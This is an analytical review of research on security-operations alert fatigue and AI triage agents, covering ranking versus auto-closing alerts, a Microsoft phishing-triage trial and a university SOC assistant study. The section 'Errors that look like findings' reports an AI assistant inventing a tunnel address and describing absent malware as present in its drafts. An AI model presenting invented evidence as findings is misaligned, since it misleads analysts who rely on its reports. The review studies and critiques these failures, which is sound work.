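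*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested lower attack rates. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate (three emails). As attacks became rarer, accuracy fell slowly at first and then more steeply.

People miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones, which is known as the prevalence effect. The total number of misses can fall as attacks become rarer, so a SOC might not notice that each remaining attack is more likely to get through.

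The two experiments are compatible if detection suffers mainly when attacks are very rare, which is how Layman and Roden interpret them. But the tasks also differed. People handling email have other work to do and no alarm to prompt them, whereas every item in the triage experiment was already under suspicion. Neither experiment had an attack rate close to the 0.01% that Yang and colleagues measured.

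Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which, as automation removes attacks, people become worse at catching those that remain. This applies to an email filter that blocks most malicious messages, but a tool that removes harmless alerts raises the proportion of attacks in the queue. A SOC therefore needs to know what its automation removes as well as how much.

### How analysts cope

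Analysts who can't investigate every alert may write suppression rules, which hide alerts that match a pattern. These work well for a known scanner that sets off the same alert every night. Ndichu and colleagues warn about blanket suppression, which also hides an attacker whose activity fits the pattern. Suppressing the "drop table" alerts only for orders of that product would be fairly safe, but suppressing every alert from that detection rule would leave the database unwatched.

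Some teams reduce alerts earlier, by collecting less data. Security Boulevard's *Anton's Alert Fatigue* (2024) lists this among the remedies the industry has tried, along with grouping alerts, adding context and tuning rules. Tuning means switching off alerts where they are false or unnecessary. The article describes it as some of the least popular advice in security operations. Collecting less data reduces the number of alerts in the queue, but it also removes evidence that an analyst may need for a different alert.

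Analysts also cope by skimming alerts by severity. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 47% of respondents said they processed alerts according to severity ratings, and 58% relied on their knowledge of normal network activity. The person who writes a rule usually sets its severity and can't know what else will happen on a particular machine. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic may each look minor, but all three on one computer in a day could mean someone is stealing data.

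Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, measured how well severity works as a guide. In one of their datasets, six rules produced 15,060 alerts in a week at one company, which shows why people want a shortcut. The researchers ranked the alerts in eight datasets by severity alone and by severity combined with four other signs: how many alerts a machine or user had, how varied they were, how rare that type of alert was and whether it came at irregular intervals.

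Each ranking's score was the chance that it would place a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one, so a shuffled queue would score 0.5. Severity alone averaged 0.72, which means an analyst skimming by severity would see the false alert first in more than a quarter of such pairs. The combination averaged 0.92, and its scores varied much less from one dataset to another.

Most of the data came from test networks, and the attack in the company's data was simulated, so the scores may not carry over to a working SOC. Even with a score of 0.92, most of the top alerts can be false if real alerts are rare enough. But Uetz and colleagues ranked alerts using simple rules and no AI, so a vendor selling an AI system that ranks alerts should have to beat those rules, not just a severity rating.

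*Security Operations Centers and the Battle between Mindfulness and Mindlessness* (Soliman, Mikkelesen and Seljåsen, 2025) reports on interviews with 12 analysts in five SOCs, who alternated between careful and automatic work to manage the demands of the job. This makes fatigue harder to recognise, because an analyst who closes a familiar alert in ten seconds may be worn out or may be saving effort for a case that needs it. Erbacher notes that researchers often assume analysts can skip obvious false positives quickly, but that nobody validates the assumption.

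### What the research has established

There is good evidence that analysts feel overloaded. Yang and colleagues cite a survey of 2,303 security staff in which 51% felt their team was overwhelmed by alerts and 55% were not entirely confident in their ability to prioritise and respond to them. There is much less evidence that their decisions get worse. For this, Ndichu and colleagues cite analysts' impressions from interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues, and similar reports from practitioners.

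It is difficult to decide how to measure alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues propose that it exists when at least one of three figures passes a limit set by the SOC: the share of alerts left uninvestigated, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, or the loss of accuracy since the start of a shift. The first can be high because a team is too small, even if its analysts are alert and careful. Only the third directly tracks a decline over time, and a SOC can't calculate it without knowing which alerts were malicious.

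Most of the research concerns software that might reduce the load. In a 2025 survey of the field, Tariq and colleagues grouped systems by whether they work alone, support an analyst's decision or learn from the analyst as the analyst learns from them. Ndichu and colleagues applied this scheme to 87 studies in their 2026 survey, putting 55 in the first group, 25 in the second and only seven in the third.

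Just nine of the 87 studies used real SOC alerts or a system in actual use, and the survey's authors had co-written four of those nine. Another 65 used public benchmarks or detailed simulations, and the remaining 13 had even weaker evidence. Only one study tested its system in more than one environment. The surveys therefore show that many methods can shrink an alert queue in a test, but not that analysts become less tired or make better decisions afterwards.

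Fatigue can also affect the software, because many systems learn from analysts' past decisions. Ndichu and colleagues point out that decisions made by tired people may contain the errors the system is supposed to correct. If analysts have spent months closing a certain alert without looking at it, the training data will show it as harmless.

### AI output as another stream of alerts

Security staff had reason to be wary of AI before language models arrived. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, and only two used tools based on machine learning. One lead analyst explained that such tools learn what is normal, but people don't do the same thing every day, so the tools produce a lot of false alarms.

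AI output reduces analysts' load mainly when it replaces something they already read. In the earlier example of a queue with 1% malicious alerts, the AI agent labelled 2,735 of 10,000 alerts malicious, and about 96% of those labels were wrong. If analysts read only those 2,735 alerts, they have far less to do, but they rely on the agent's judgment about the rest. If they still open all 10,000, the labels add to their reading.

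Reading even a one-minute AI summary for each of the 1,019 daily alerts in the first example would add 17 hours of work a day, so the summaries would have to save more than a minute per alert to be worthwhile. Ndichu and colleagues also count the time analysts spend switching between tools, which they spend even when the AI's answer is right.

Poor explanations make this worse. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they had little respect for alarms from closed commercial products that gave a one-sentence description and no reason. They had to research these alarms themselves or, if the data wasn't available, leave them unresolved. An AI verdict without evidence, even a fluently worded one, puts analysts in the same position.

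In laboratory experiments that Layman and Roden review, participants who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on roughly that share of alarms. When they had no good way to check the alarms, they tended to obey all of them or ignore all of them, because either was quicker than trying to work out which were true.

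## Deciding which alerts an analyst still reviews

A SOC that receives more alerts than people can check has three ways to use an AI's judgement of them. It can rank the alerts, attach a verdict to each, or close the ones the AI judges harmless. The choice matters most when the AI mistakes an attack for harmless activity. An analyst may still reach an alert that the AI ranked low, or doubt one that it labelled "harmless", but will see a closed alert only by looking for it.

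### Reordering the queue

*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes the software that orders the queue in Microsoft Defender, which groups related alerts into incidents. The software ranks incidents but does not give verdicts on them or close them. It scores each incident by adding up values for its components, such as the detector that fired, the attack technique and any critical server involved. Rare components add more, and repeats of the same component add less each time. Microsoft's security researchers also adjust some weights by hand, mostly to lower the scores of components they know to be noisy. Because the score is a sum, the product can show the analyst the largest terms, which are the actual reasons for the ranking.

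To test it, security researchers went through the full queues of 1,000 customer organisations and picked the incidents that deserved attention first, without seeing any software's ranking. The table shows the average share of each method's top ten that also appeared in the researchers' top ten.

| Order | Match with experts' top ten |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's software | 92.8% |
| Severity | 52.1% |
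| Number of alerts | 46.7% |
| Arrival time | 13.7% |
| Random | 9.5% |

Working in order of arrival was barely better than working in random order. Without the hand-set weights, the software's rate of agreement fell to 79.3%. The weights are based on the judgement of Microsoft's own security researchers, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared view of what is urgent.

Whether the order helps analysts is less clear. They kept the default order in 97.4% of 354,403 sessions, which could mean that they liked it or that they never thought about changing it. Where the software's top ten differed from a severity ranking, analysts opened the details of the software's choices 56% more often, but those incidents were also higher on the screen because the queue was in the software's order. Freitas and colleagues therefore treat these figures as evidence of engagement, not productivity.

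Ranking alerts has a practical advantage over closing some of them. Uetz and colleagues point out that analysts can work down a ranked list until their time runs out, whereas a fixed cut-off usually leaves them with too many alerts or too few. If analysts finish the queue every day, though, the ranking affects only how soon they reach an attack and doesn't reduce their total work.

### The Microsoft phishing trial

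In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, James Bono of Microsoft studied an agent that judges emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono tested ordering the emails, giving verdicts on them and closing their alerts. He recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company and randomly assigned them to three groups.

| Group | Analysts | Order of emails | AI verdict shown |
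|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | No |
| Blind | 59 | AI-flagged emails first | No |
| Aware | 56 | AI-flagged emails first | Yes, with a short reason |

Each participant classified 25 emails as malicious or not and could not change an answer later. For each email, they could open a folder of screenshots, text and attachments. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were malicious.

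The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to create its mistakes. He reversed the verdict on some emails and attached a reason that suited the new verdict. For example, he gave a malicious email imitating Microsoft 365 the reason the agent had used to clear a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email labeled "not malicious" and one harmless email labeled "malicious". The other 23 verdicts were correct, including four "malicious" ones. The AI therefore had 80% precision and 80% recall, close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples. The aware group knew that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

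Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email. Bono ranked them on points and on speed, multiplied the two percentiles, and paid them according to the result: $85 for the top tenth, $70 and $55 for the next two tenths, $35 for everyone else who made an honest effort, and $15 for those who did not.

This scheme rewarded copying the AI. Someone who accepted every verdict without checking it would have scored 35 of the 40 possible points, while the published percentages imply an average of about 33 for the aware group and 29 for the controls. They would also have been the fastest, and would have been paid well unless the check for honest effort caught them. A missed attack was penalized only four times as heavily as a false alarm, and the ratio is probably far higher in a real SOC.

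When analysts reviewed all 25 emails, the AI saved little time. The aware group took 50.5 minutes and the controls 56.9, a difference that could easily be chance. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but two seconds per email is too short to open and judge one, so the figures make sense only as minutes.) Both groups found about 4.1 of the five malicious emails. The AI's verdicts reduced false alarms from about seven per queue to about three.

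The large gain appears only when nobody reviews the emails the AI has cleared, and no group worked that way. Bono calculated the gain using only the aware group's performance on the flagged emails, which matches how the product operates. He then compared the number of malicious emails analysts would find per minute with the controls' rate.

| Malicious emails | AI precision | Found per minute, relative to controls | Share of gain from not reviewing closed emails |
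|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

The headline 6.5-fold gain is based on an AI that never flags a harmless email. At the precision Microsoft normally measures, the gain is fivefold for the same mix of emails. It would be larger where malicious emails are rarer, and Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of reported emails are false positives.

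Bono calculated the last column the same way for the blind group, who never saw a verdict. In his introduction, he attributes this 83% to the agent's ability to "prioritize the queue", but reordering alone would not produce it if analysts finish the queue. A control analyst has to open eight or nine emails to reach a malicious one, and closing the cleared emails removes most of that work.

The calculation also leaves out attacks that the AI mistakenly closes, because it includes the AI's precision and the analysts' accuracy on flagged emails but not the AI's recall. An AI that flagged only one email, correctly, would get the same productivity score as one that flagged every attack and nothing else.

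Bono reports recall separately and finds that letting an error-free AI close alerts raised analysts' recall from 79% to 88%. If the AI's own recall were 80%, analysts would catch 88% of the malicious emails that reached them, or 70% of all malicious emails. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates that this is four percentage points below the controls, a difference that is not statistically significant. One of his research questions was whether recall stayed within about three points of manual work, and his estimate is outside that range, so his conclusion that the productivity gains did not reduce protection is too strong.

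### Whether analysts checked the verdicts

Bono also concludes that analysts did not accept the AI's "malicious" verdicts without scrutiny. The next table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the AI. The control group never saw the AI's verdicts, so its column shows how often people reach the same answer from the email alone.

| AI verdict | Aware | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
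| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | 6 points |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% | 6 points |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

The second row shows the test for rubber-stamping, which used one email per analyst. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +25 points, so the trial was too small to tell whether the verdict made analysts slightly more careful or led a quarter of them to flag a harmless email they would otherwise have cleared.

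Bono's other evidence is that the aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the controls did. But four of the aware group's five malicious emails were among the first five in the queue, when analysts were still getting used to the task. The controls' malicious emails could appear anywhere in the queue. The blind group saw emails in the same order as the aware group, so its times could show how much of the difference came from position, but Bono does not report them.

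The result in the last row is much clearer, though it also rests on one email each. Analysts who saw the AI clear a malicious email missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the controls. The 95% interval for the difference is about 12 to 46 points.

The verdicts may not fully explain the aware group's misses. After the first five emails, only one of that group's remaining 20 was malicious, while the controls' emails were 20% malicious throughout. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), so the aware group might have missed more even with the verdicts hidden. The blind group's miss rate could settle this question too, but Bono does not report it.

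Accepting a "not malicious" verdict was usually reasonable, because the analysts knew that 95% of those verdicts were correct. Bono argues that this leaves little reason to show people the emails the AI has cleared. But the aware group still caught 54% of the attacks the AI had cleared. Whether reviewing cleared emails is worth the time depends on how many attacks the AI clears and how much damage each one does.

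All these results depend on a small number of emails: 11 malicious ones, ten false clearances made from them, and five false alarms. Different emails could have been easier or harder to judge, and intervals based on the number of analysts do not include that uncertainty. The analysts lacked the knowledge of senders and projects that an employee would have. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

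### How often automatic closing hides attacks

Many alerts can be closed without AI. Elastic's own security team first runs fixed database queries, up to 16 for alerts that involve a network address, and closes an alert if any query finds a known harmless explanation. An AI agent then assesses the remaining alerts. The system closes only those the agent labels "false positive" with high confidence, and opens a case for each of the others. Elastic reports that a 30-minute investigation now takes under three minutes, but this doesn't show whether the closures were correct.

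Fixed rules can also hide attacks. One of Elastic's published queries closes an alert if its network address had a low-risk login in the past 24 hours, without checking which user logged in. If an employee logs in normally from a hotel, the query could close an alert about an intruder using a colleague's password on the same network. Elastic's engineers choose which detection rules use each check, and this one is safer where only the company's staff share an address. Anyone on the team can find the weakness by reading the query, though, and correct it.

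Sophos, a managed security provider, closes alerts by predicting what its analysts would do. In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) trained a model on past triage decisions. Its main inputs are how often analysts investigated similar alerts over the past day, week and month, for the same customer and across all customers. The model estimates the chance that an analyst would investigate a new alert, and the system closes the alert if that chance is below a chosen limit. Raising the limit closes more alerts but also misses more attacks.

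Over six months, the system handled about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. It wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation, which the researchers estimated at fewer than one a week per customer. In all but two of these cases, the same attack set off another alert that stayed open. In the two exceptions, the model had learned from earlier alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

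These are the strongest figures available from live use, although two of the three researchers work for Sophos. The miss rate is based on analysts' checks of a sample of the alerts that the system would have closed, so it excludes any attacks those analysts also overlooked.

A system that has closed alerts safely may later miss threats. Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, tuned an AI agent on four kinds of alert at a large company's SOC. They accepted instructions only if the agent caught every threat in 100 past alerts when using them. If no instructions met that standard, the alerts went to people. On 150 later alerts of each kind, the agent again caught every threat in three kinds, but it caught only 80.7% of threats in the fourth.

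A perfect score on past alerts is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the four tuning sets, one contained only eight threats and another only nine. An agent that misses 28% of threats would catch all nine about one time in 20. The researchers also searched many versions of the instructions for one that scored perfectly, which makes a lucky result more likely.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) studied why agents dismiss attacks. They gave five standard agent designs 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of them related to an attack, and let the agents search the logs. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

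Many of the errors began when an agent's searches around an attack alert found no records. In those cases, four of the five designs dismissed the alert at least 88% of the time, although an empty result may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own answer made things worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but made 79 right ones wrong.

The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third decides between them. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the other designs.

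The test set makes this improvement hard to interpret. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, while the new system missed seven. Most of the attack alerts also came from scans for weaknesses, and many SOCs would reasonably dismiss a scan that failed. The test shows that an agent can search the logs and write a plausible explanation but still close alerts that a one-line rule would have escalated.

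### When reviewing closed alerts pays

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the AI has 80% precision and 80% recall. It flags 120 emails, 96 of them malicious, and closes the other 880, 24 of them malicious. The trial's figures for the aware group give a rough idea of what analysts would achieve.

| | Review flagged emails only | Review closed emails too |
|---|---|---|
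| Analyst time | 5 hours | 32 hours |
| Malicious emails caught | 84 | 97 |
| Harmless emails escalated | 13 | 133 |

Reviewing the 880 closed emails takes about 26 hours at 1.8 minutes each. Analysts catch about 13 of the 24 malicious ones and wrongly escalate about 120 (14%) of the harmless ones. They find about one malicious email every two hours, compared with one in under four minutes among the flagged emails. A SOC that is short of time should finish the flagged emails first.

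Whether to go on to the closed ones depends on what a caught attack is worth. Reviewing them pays if

*value of catching one attack > (review time + chance of a false escalation × time it takes) ÷ chance of catching an attack.*

Here, the chance of a false escalation per closed email is 120 in 880, or 13.6%, and the chance of catching an attack is 13 in 880, or about 1.5%. If a senior analyst needs 30 minutes to deal with a false escalation, the right-hand side is (1.8 + 0.136 × 30) ÷ 0.0147, or about 400 minutes. Review is therefore worthwhile if catching an attack saves more than 6.7 hours of work on average, or about $400 at an assumed $60 an hour.

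More than two-thirds of that time goes to false escalations. If senior analysts could settle each one in five minutes, the threshold would fall below three hours.

The value has to be an average over all the malicious emails that analysts would catch, including those that no employee would have acted on. Even as an average, $400 is a low threshold. With the $10.22 million breach cost that Casoria and colleagues used, the review would be justified if about one missed email in 25,000 led to a breach. It still may not be worth doing in every SOC, because the team has to find 26 hours for the review and another 60 for the false escalations. If those hours are taken from investigating more serious alerts, the malicious emails caught should be compared with the attacks analysts would have found in those investigations.

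The answer changes quickly as the AI gets better or attacks get rarer. The table below applies the same rule to two more queues, using the error rates of the agent in *SIR-Bench*. The figures for analysts still come from the trial, although the agent investigates cloud incidents rather than emails.

| Queue | Attacks per 1,000 closed cases | Work that one catch must save |
|---|---|---|
| 12% malicious, AI precision and recall 80% | 27 | 6.7 hours |
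| 12% malicious, SIR-Bench error rates | 5 | 34 hours |
| 1% malicious, SIR-Bench error rates | 0.4 | About 460 hours |

In the last queue, catching an attack would have to save several months of one person's work to justify the review. The true figure is probably higher, because this estimate assumes that analysts still catch 54% of attacks when fewer than one in 2,000 closed cases is an attack.

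Better analysts would lower the threshold, but the room for that may be limited. According to *SIR-Bench*, second-tier analysts under time pressure typically detect 85% to 90% of real incidents, less than the agent's 97%. They also wrongly escalate 20% to 30% of harmless cases, more than the 14% assumed here.

Having analysts review the alerts that the AI flags also has a drawback, because they dismiss some real attacks. In the phishing example, analysts reject about 12 malicious emails that the AI correctly flagged. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) shows the same effect in a mathematical model that assumes analysts recognise 90% of real attacks. When they review all alerts instead of 12%, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. The result follows directly from that assumption, but it is still a reason to make analysts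 give evidence when they overrule a "malicious" verdict.

### Random audits and targeted review

A SOC that cannot review every closed alert can check a random sample to estimate how many attacks the AI misses and to detect when that number rises. In the phishing example, reviewing a tenth of the 880 closed emails would take about 2.6 hours and find one or two attacks. Analysts would find about the same number of attacks per hour if they reviewed all 880.

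The auditor should not see the AI's verdict. In the trial, analysts who saw a wrong clearance caught 54% of the attacks, while controls who saw no verdict caught 83%. But the controls also flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the AI had correctly cleared. An audit of 88 emails would produce about 30 false flags alongside two real attacks, and a second person would have to sort them out, which is manageable for a sample. Hiding the verdicts for all 880 emails would catch about seven more attacks but add about 180 false escalations.

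A single clean audit is weak evidence that the AI is catching attacks. Even with the verdicts hidden, an auditor checking 88 emails would find no attack about one time in eight, although the AI was missing a fifth of all attacks. A SOC therefore has to combine audit results over weeks. In the earlier queue with 1% malicious alerts, the AI misses only three attacks in more than 7,000 closed alerts. A random tenth of those alerts would usually contain none of the three, so when misses are this rare, a SOC would need to plant cases to test the AI.

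Sophos samples alerts from each category so that common types don't crowd out rare ones. Anyone copying this has to weight the results by category size to get the overall miss rate. Turcotte and colleagues sample for another reason. Their model learns from analysts' decisions, and if people never saw the alerts it closed, it would have only its own past decisions to learn from. For the same reason, they leave automatically closed alerts out of the training data.

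When audits find errors, the agent should be corrected. Chen and colleagues would retune their agent as soon as a check finds one wrongly closed threat, or when its overall accuracy drops significantly. They would use only recent alerts, because the right answer can change. For example, an address that was a threat last month may be harmless now if the firewall blocks it.

Some closed alerts are worth a full review even when the rest are not. Suppose half of the 24 missed emails were among 88 with a recognisable feature, such as a payment request from a new sender. Reviewing just those 88 would be worthwhile if catching an attack saved more than about 1.2 hours, instead of 6.7. A SOC can find such features only by looking at past misses, so it still needs the random sample to discover new kinds of mistakes.

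Buyers may have to arrange all this themselves. Microsoft's documentation for the agent in the trial, now called the Security Alert Triage Agent, lists three performance measures (daily activity, average triage time and computing capacity used) but no miss rate. Microsoft has also begun extending the agent to cloud and identity alerts, which the trial did not test. One of these alerts flags an account compromised after an attacker tried common passwords on many accounts. The intruder already has access by then, so wrongly closing the alert is likely to do far more harm than missing a phishing email that nobody has clicked.

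## Making AI findings quick to check

The time it takes to check an AI draft affects how many alerts analysts can review, and also seems to determine whether they use the draft at all. Analysts at one university largely ignored an AI assistant even though its text was correct, and began using it once they could see where the text came from.

### The university SOC study

Banstola and colleagues spent 14 months in a large university's SOC. Two doctoral students worked regular shifts there as first-tier analysts, alongside 10 to 20 student analysts, and designed an AI assistant around that work.

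Given a ticket, the assistant looks up the outside address or domain in reputation services. It then searches the SIEM for the internal address that contacted it, finds which device was using that address, and identifies the owner. It drafts a report in the SOC's usual format, with a verdict, the evidence and a recommended action. It can only read from the SOC's systems, so a run that goes wrong wastes time but doesn't change anything in them.

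The researchers first used the assistant on their own tickets. In late April 2026 they opened it to experienced analysts, who chose which tickets to give it. By the end of July, six analysts had used it on 108 tickets, though three of them handled 100 of those.

For each ticket, the researchers compared the AI's draft with the report the analyst filed, using a similarity score that ignores word order. The median score was 96.7%. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and machines.

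Analysts tended to keep nearly all of a draft or reject it. Fifty-nine tickets scored at least 95%, 28 scored below 75%, and only 21 fell in between. On 91 tickets, the analyst sent the assistant nothing after the opening request. When analysts did write again, they discarded the draft's text 24% of the time, compared with 7% when they didn't. They probably wrote mostly when something had already gone wrong, but the conversation often didn't make the draft usable.

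### Why screenshots succeeded where text had failed

The first version of the assistant described the results of each lookup in words. The information was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on running every query again. The analysts' own reports always included screenshots from the sources. The researchers therefore made the software open the web page behind each lookup and attach a screenshot of it to the draft, but left the investigation unchanged.

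When an AI writes that a reputation service flagged an address, an analyst can't tell whether the claim is true or invented without repeating the lookup. A separate piece of software takes the screenshot from the source, and the language model can't fake one because it produces only text. The analyst can check the claim against the screenshot at a glance and file the screenshot as proof. Analysts kept all the screenshots in 78 of the 105 tickets handled after the change, and some of them in another 17.

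The median similarity score was 50% before the change and 96.7% after it, but the earlier figure comes from only three tickets. Judging from the published median and mean, two of them scored about 50% and the third at least 98%. If analysts had accepted one more of the three drafts, the earlier median would have been about as high as the later one. Banstola and colleagues therefore don't treat the two figures as a controlled comparison.

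The number of tickets is better evidence. Analysts gave the assistant three tickets in the first four weeks and 105 in the next nine. In the last four weeks of usage tracking, it handled 48% of the SOC's tickets. Growing familiarity and changes in who was on shift may explain part of the increase. The researchers were also on hand throughout to answer questions about their tool.

The screenshots may instead have mainly saved analysts a chore. Analysts had to attach pictures to their reports anyway, so a text-only draft left them much of the work. The study can't separate this from quicker checking, because nobody recorded whether analysts looked closely at the pictures. The SOC saves time either way, but the screenshots protect it against errors only if analysts look at them closely. The assistant's evidence was also often incomplete by the analysts' standards, since they added at least one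 screenshot of their own on 51 of the 108 tickets.

Layout seems to have mattered too. Analysts could rewrite the assistant's instructions, including the order of its steps and the format of its report. The median score was 70% for the 38 tickets that used the original instructions, 94% for the 15 that used a version in which the researchers had changed only the report's layout, and 98% for the 55 that used an analyst's own version. These groups differ in other ways, because the analysts who wrote their own instructions were probably the keenest users.

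### Keeping the content, rejecting the judgement

An analyst may disagree with the AI even when the similarity score is high. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts kept at least some of the draft's content in 91% of tickets, but its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%. The table compares the AI's verdicts with the analysts' decisions.

| AI's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Left uncertain | Closed as malicious | Recommendation kept |
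|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 | 20 |

Even the 69% figure overstates agreement, because it includes benign drafts, which recommend doing nothing and so give the analyst no action to reject. On the other 70 tickets, analysts kept the recommendation on 36 (51%). In two of the rejections, someone had already taken the action. Analysts who rejected a recommendation usually deleted only the last few sentences of the draft and filed the rest, so a SOC that measured acceptance by the amount of AI text in its reports would miss this disagreement.

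Of the 26 "uncertain" drafts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from a single rule, which looks for the default web addresses of Cloudflare tunnels. A tunnel makes a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. Intruders use tunnels to control malware, but students also use them for ordinary projects, and this university network was full of students' own devices. Each alert looked odd in isolation, so the AI marked it uncertain. The analysts knew how common such tunnels were on campus, but none of the AI's tools could provide that information.

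A security operations center (SOC) could make some AI findings quicker to check by showing how analysts closed earlier alerts from the same rule. But those closures can be wrong, and they wouldn't help with new kinds of alert, which may be common. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automated investigation, examined 596 randomly chosen alerts and found that more than half had no precedent.

Nobody independently rechecked the 26 tickets, so the analysts' confidence doesn't prove that every tunnel was harmless. Most tunnels belong to students, but knowing this does little to help an analyst spot one that doesn't. The analysts also deleted the AI's statement of doubt in all 26 cases, so a later reader would see a benign verdict with no sign of doubt. If analysts recorded why they closed a ticket, such as "student's own laptop, tunnels are common here", a reviewer could check the reason.

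In seven tickets, the AI's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. The researchers count only one as a clear AI error. Four others involved incoming attack traffic that the firewall had already blocked. Both verdicts were defensible in those four, because the AI was judging the traffic itself while the analysts were judging its outcome. Stating separately in the draft whether the traffic was an attack and whether it succeeded would have removed most of the disagreement.

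### Errors that look like findings

The clear error began when a Windows machine contacted a harmless service that reports a computer's public internet address. Password-stealing malware also uses such services, and the alert included one known malware file as background. The assistant found no matching activity on the machine but still described the malware as if it were present. It also looked the file up in VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from dozens of security scanners. Even a genuine screenshot of that page would not show whether the malware was on this machine.

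Another mistake was harder to see. On a Cloudflare ticket, the assistant flagged as suspicious a tunnel address that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup. The invented address had the usual format, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real result. The analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the address had come from.

Banstola and colleagues regard this as evidence that analysts stayed vigilant. But one catch doesn't show how often analysts notice invented evidence, and these were experienced analysts trying out an experimental tool. By the last two weeks, one of them said "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the assistant). That could reflect a good tool, a loss of caution or both.

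Software could catch this kind of invention more reliably than people can. It would compare every address, domain and file identifier in the draft with the alert and the lookup results, and mark any that appear in neither. This check would miss the password-stealer error, because that file appears in the alert.

Screenshots and automatic matching would not reveal what a draft omits. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) studied AI summaries of 50 real incidents with 18 analysts. Summaries that the AI wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and the AI wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent.

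The result supports giving the AI's summary to someone who has worked on the incident, because that person knows what should be in it. A manager or customer who receives only the summary can open the sources for each statement, but doing so won't show which events are missing. Listing the systems the AI searched, the period it covered and any searches that returned nothing would at least show the reader where to look. On 12 of the university's tickets, the assistant's lookups failed to identify the device, user or content involved, and analysts filled in the missing details by hand.

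### How much time the assistant saved

Only three analysts closed enough tickets for a meaningful comparison. The researchers asked them before the trial how long tickets took by hand, and afterwards how much time the assistant saved.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with AI | Estimate by hand | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar | About 40% |
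| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex | 10 minutes per ticket |

Banstola and colleagues conclude that the assistant saved these analysts 30–50% of their time. That is plausible for A2 and A3, especially since the measured times include interruptions. A user study in *SherAgent* also found that analysts take 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate a high-severity alert by hand, although the university's tickets may have been easier.

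A5's figures are harder to reconcile. If the tickets were routine, A5 took more than twice as long with the assistant as without it. If the assistant saved 10 minutes, A5 would have needed about 31 minutes by hand, slightly above A5's own range for complex tickets. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the assistant, and may have picked ones that suited it. The assistant probably saved time for two of the three analysts, but the data don't support a reliable percentage.

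The time taken to close tickets may also understate the benefit. A2 said the assistant left more time to investigate tickets in depth, and an analyst who uses the saved minutes that way will not close tickets any faster.

### Explanations that analysts want

For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24, most of them first- and second-tier analysts. The interviewees wanted to know what had happened and what to do next, whereas developers of AI for security often try to earn analysts' trust by explaining how a model reached its verdict. "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations," one interviewee said. Senior analysts doing forensic work wanted more detail, including how the model worked.

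A common type of explanation marks the parts of the input that most influenced the model. For a failed login by the user "admin", it might highlight the words "invalid user" and "admin". This adds little, because analysts can already see those words in the log. Rastogi and colleagues suggest reporting instead that the same address tried to log in to several machines, that "admin" isn't a valid user on this one, and that the pattern matches a known attack campaign.

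Analysts can and should check each of those statements. The address in the example, 192.168.3.45, belongs to a range reserved for private networks, so an outside list of attackers' addresses couldn't identify it. The match with a known campaign must rest on other evidence, which a good explanation would include.

*PROVEX* (2025), a system that explains intrusion alerts, lists the events behind an alert. For example, an entry might record that a web server program started a command shell for the first time. An analyst can find that event in the logs, but a new event isn't necessarily malicious. Only the developers and their peers have judged whether these explanations help.

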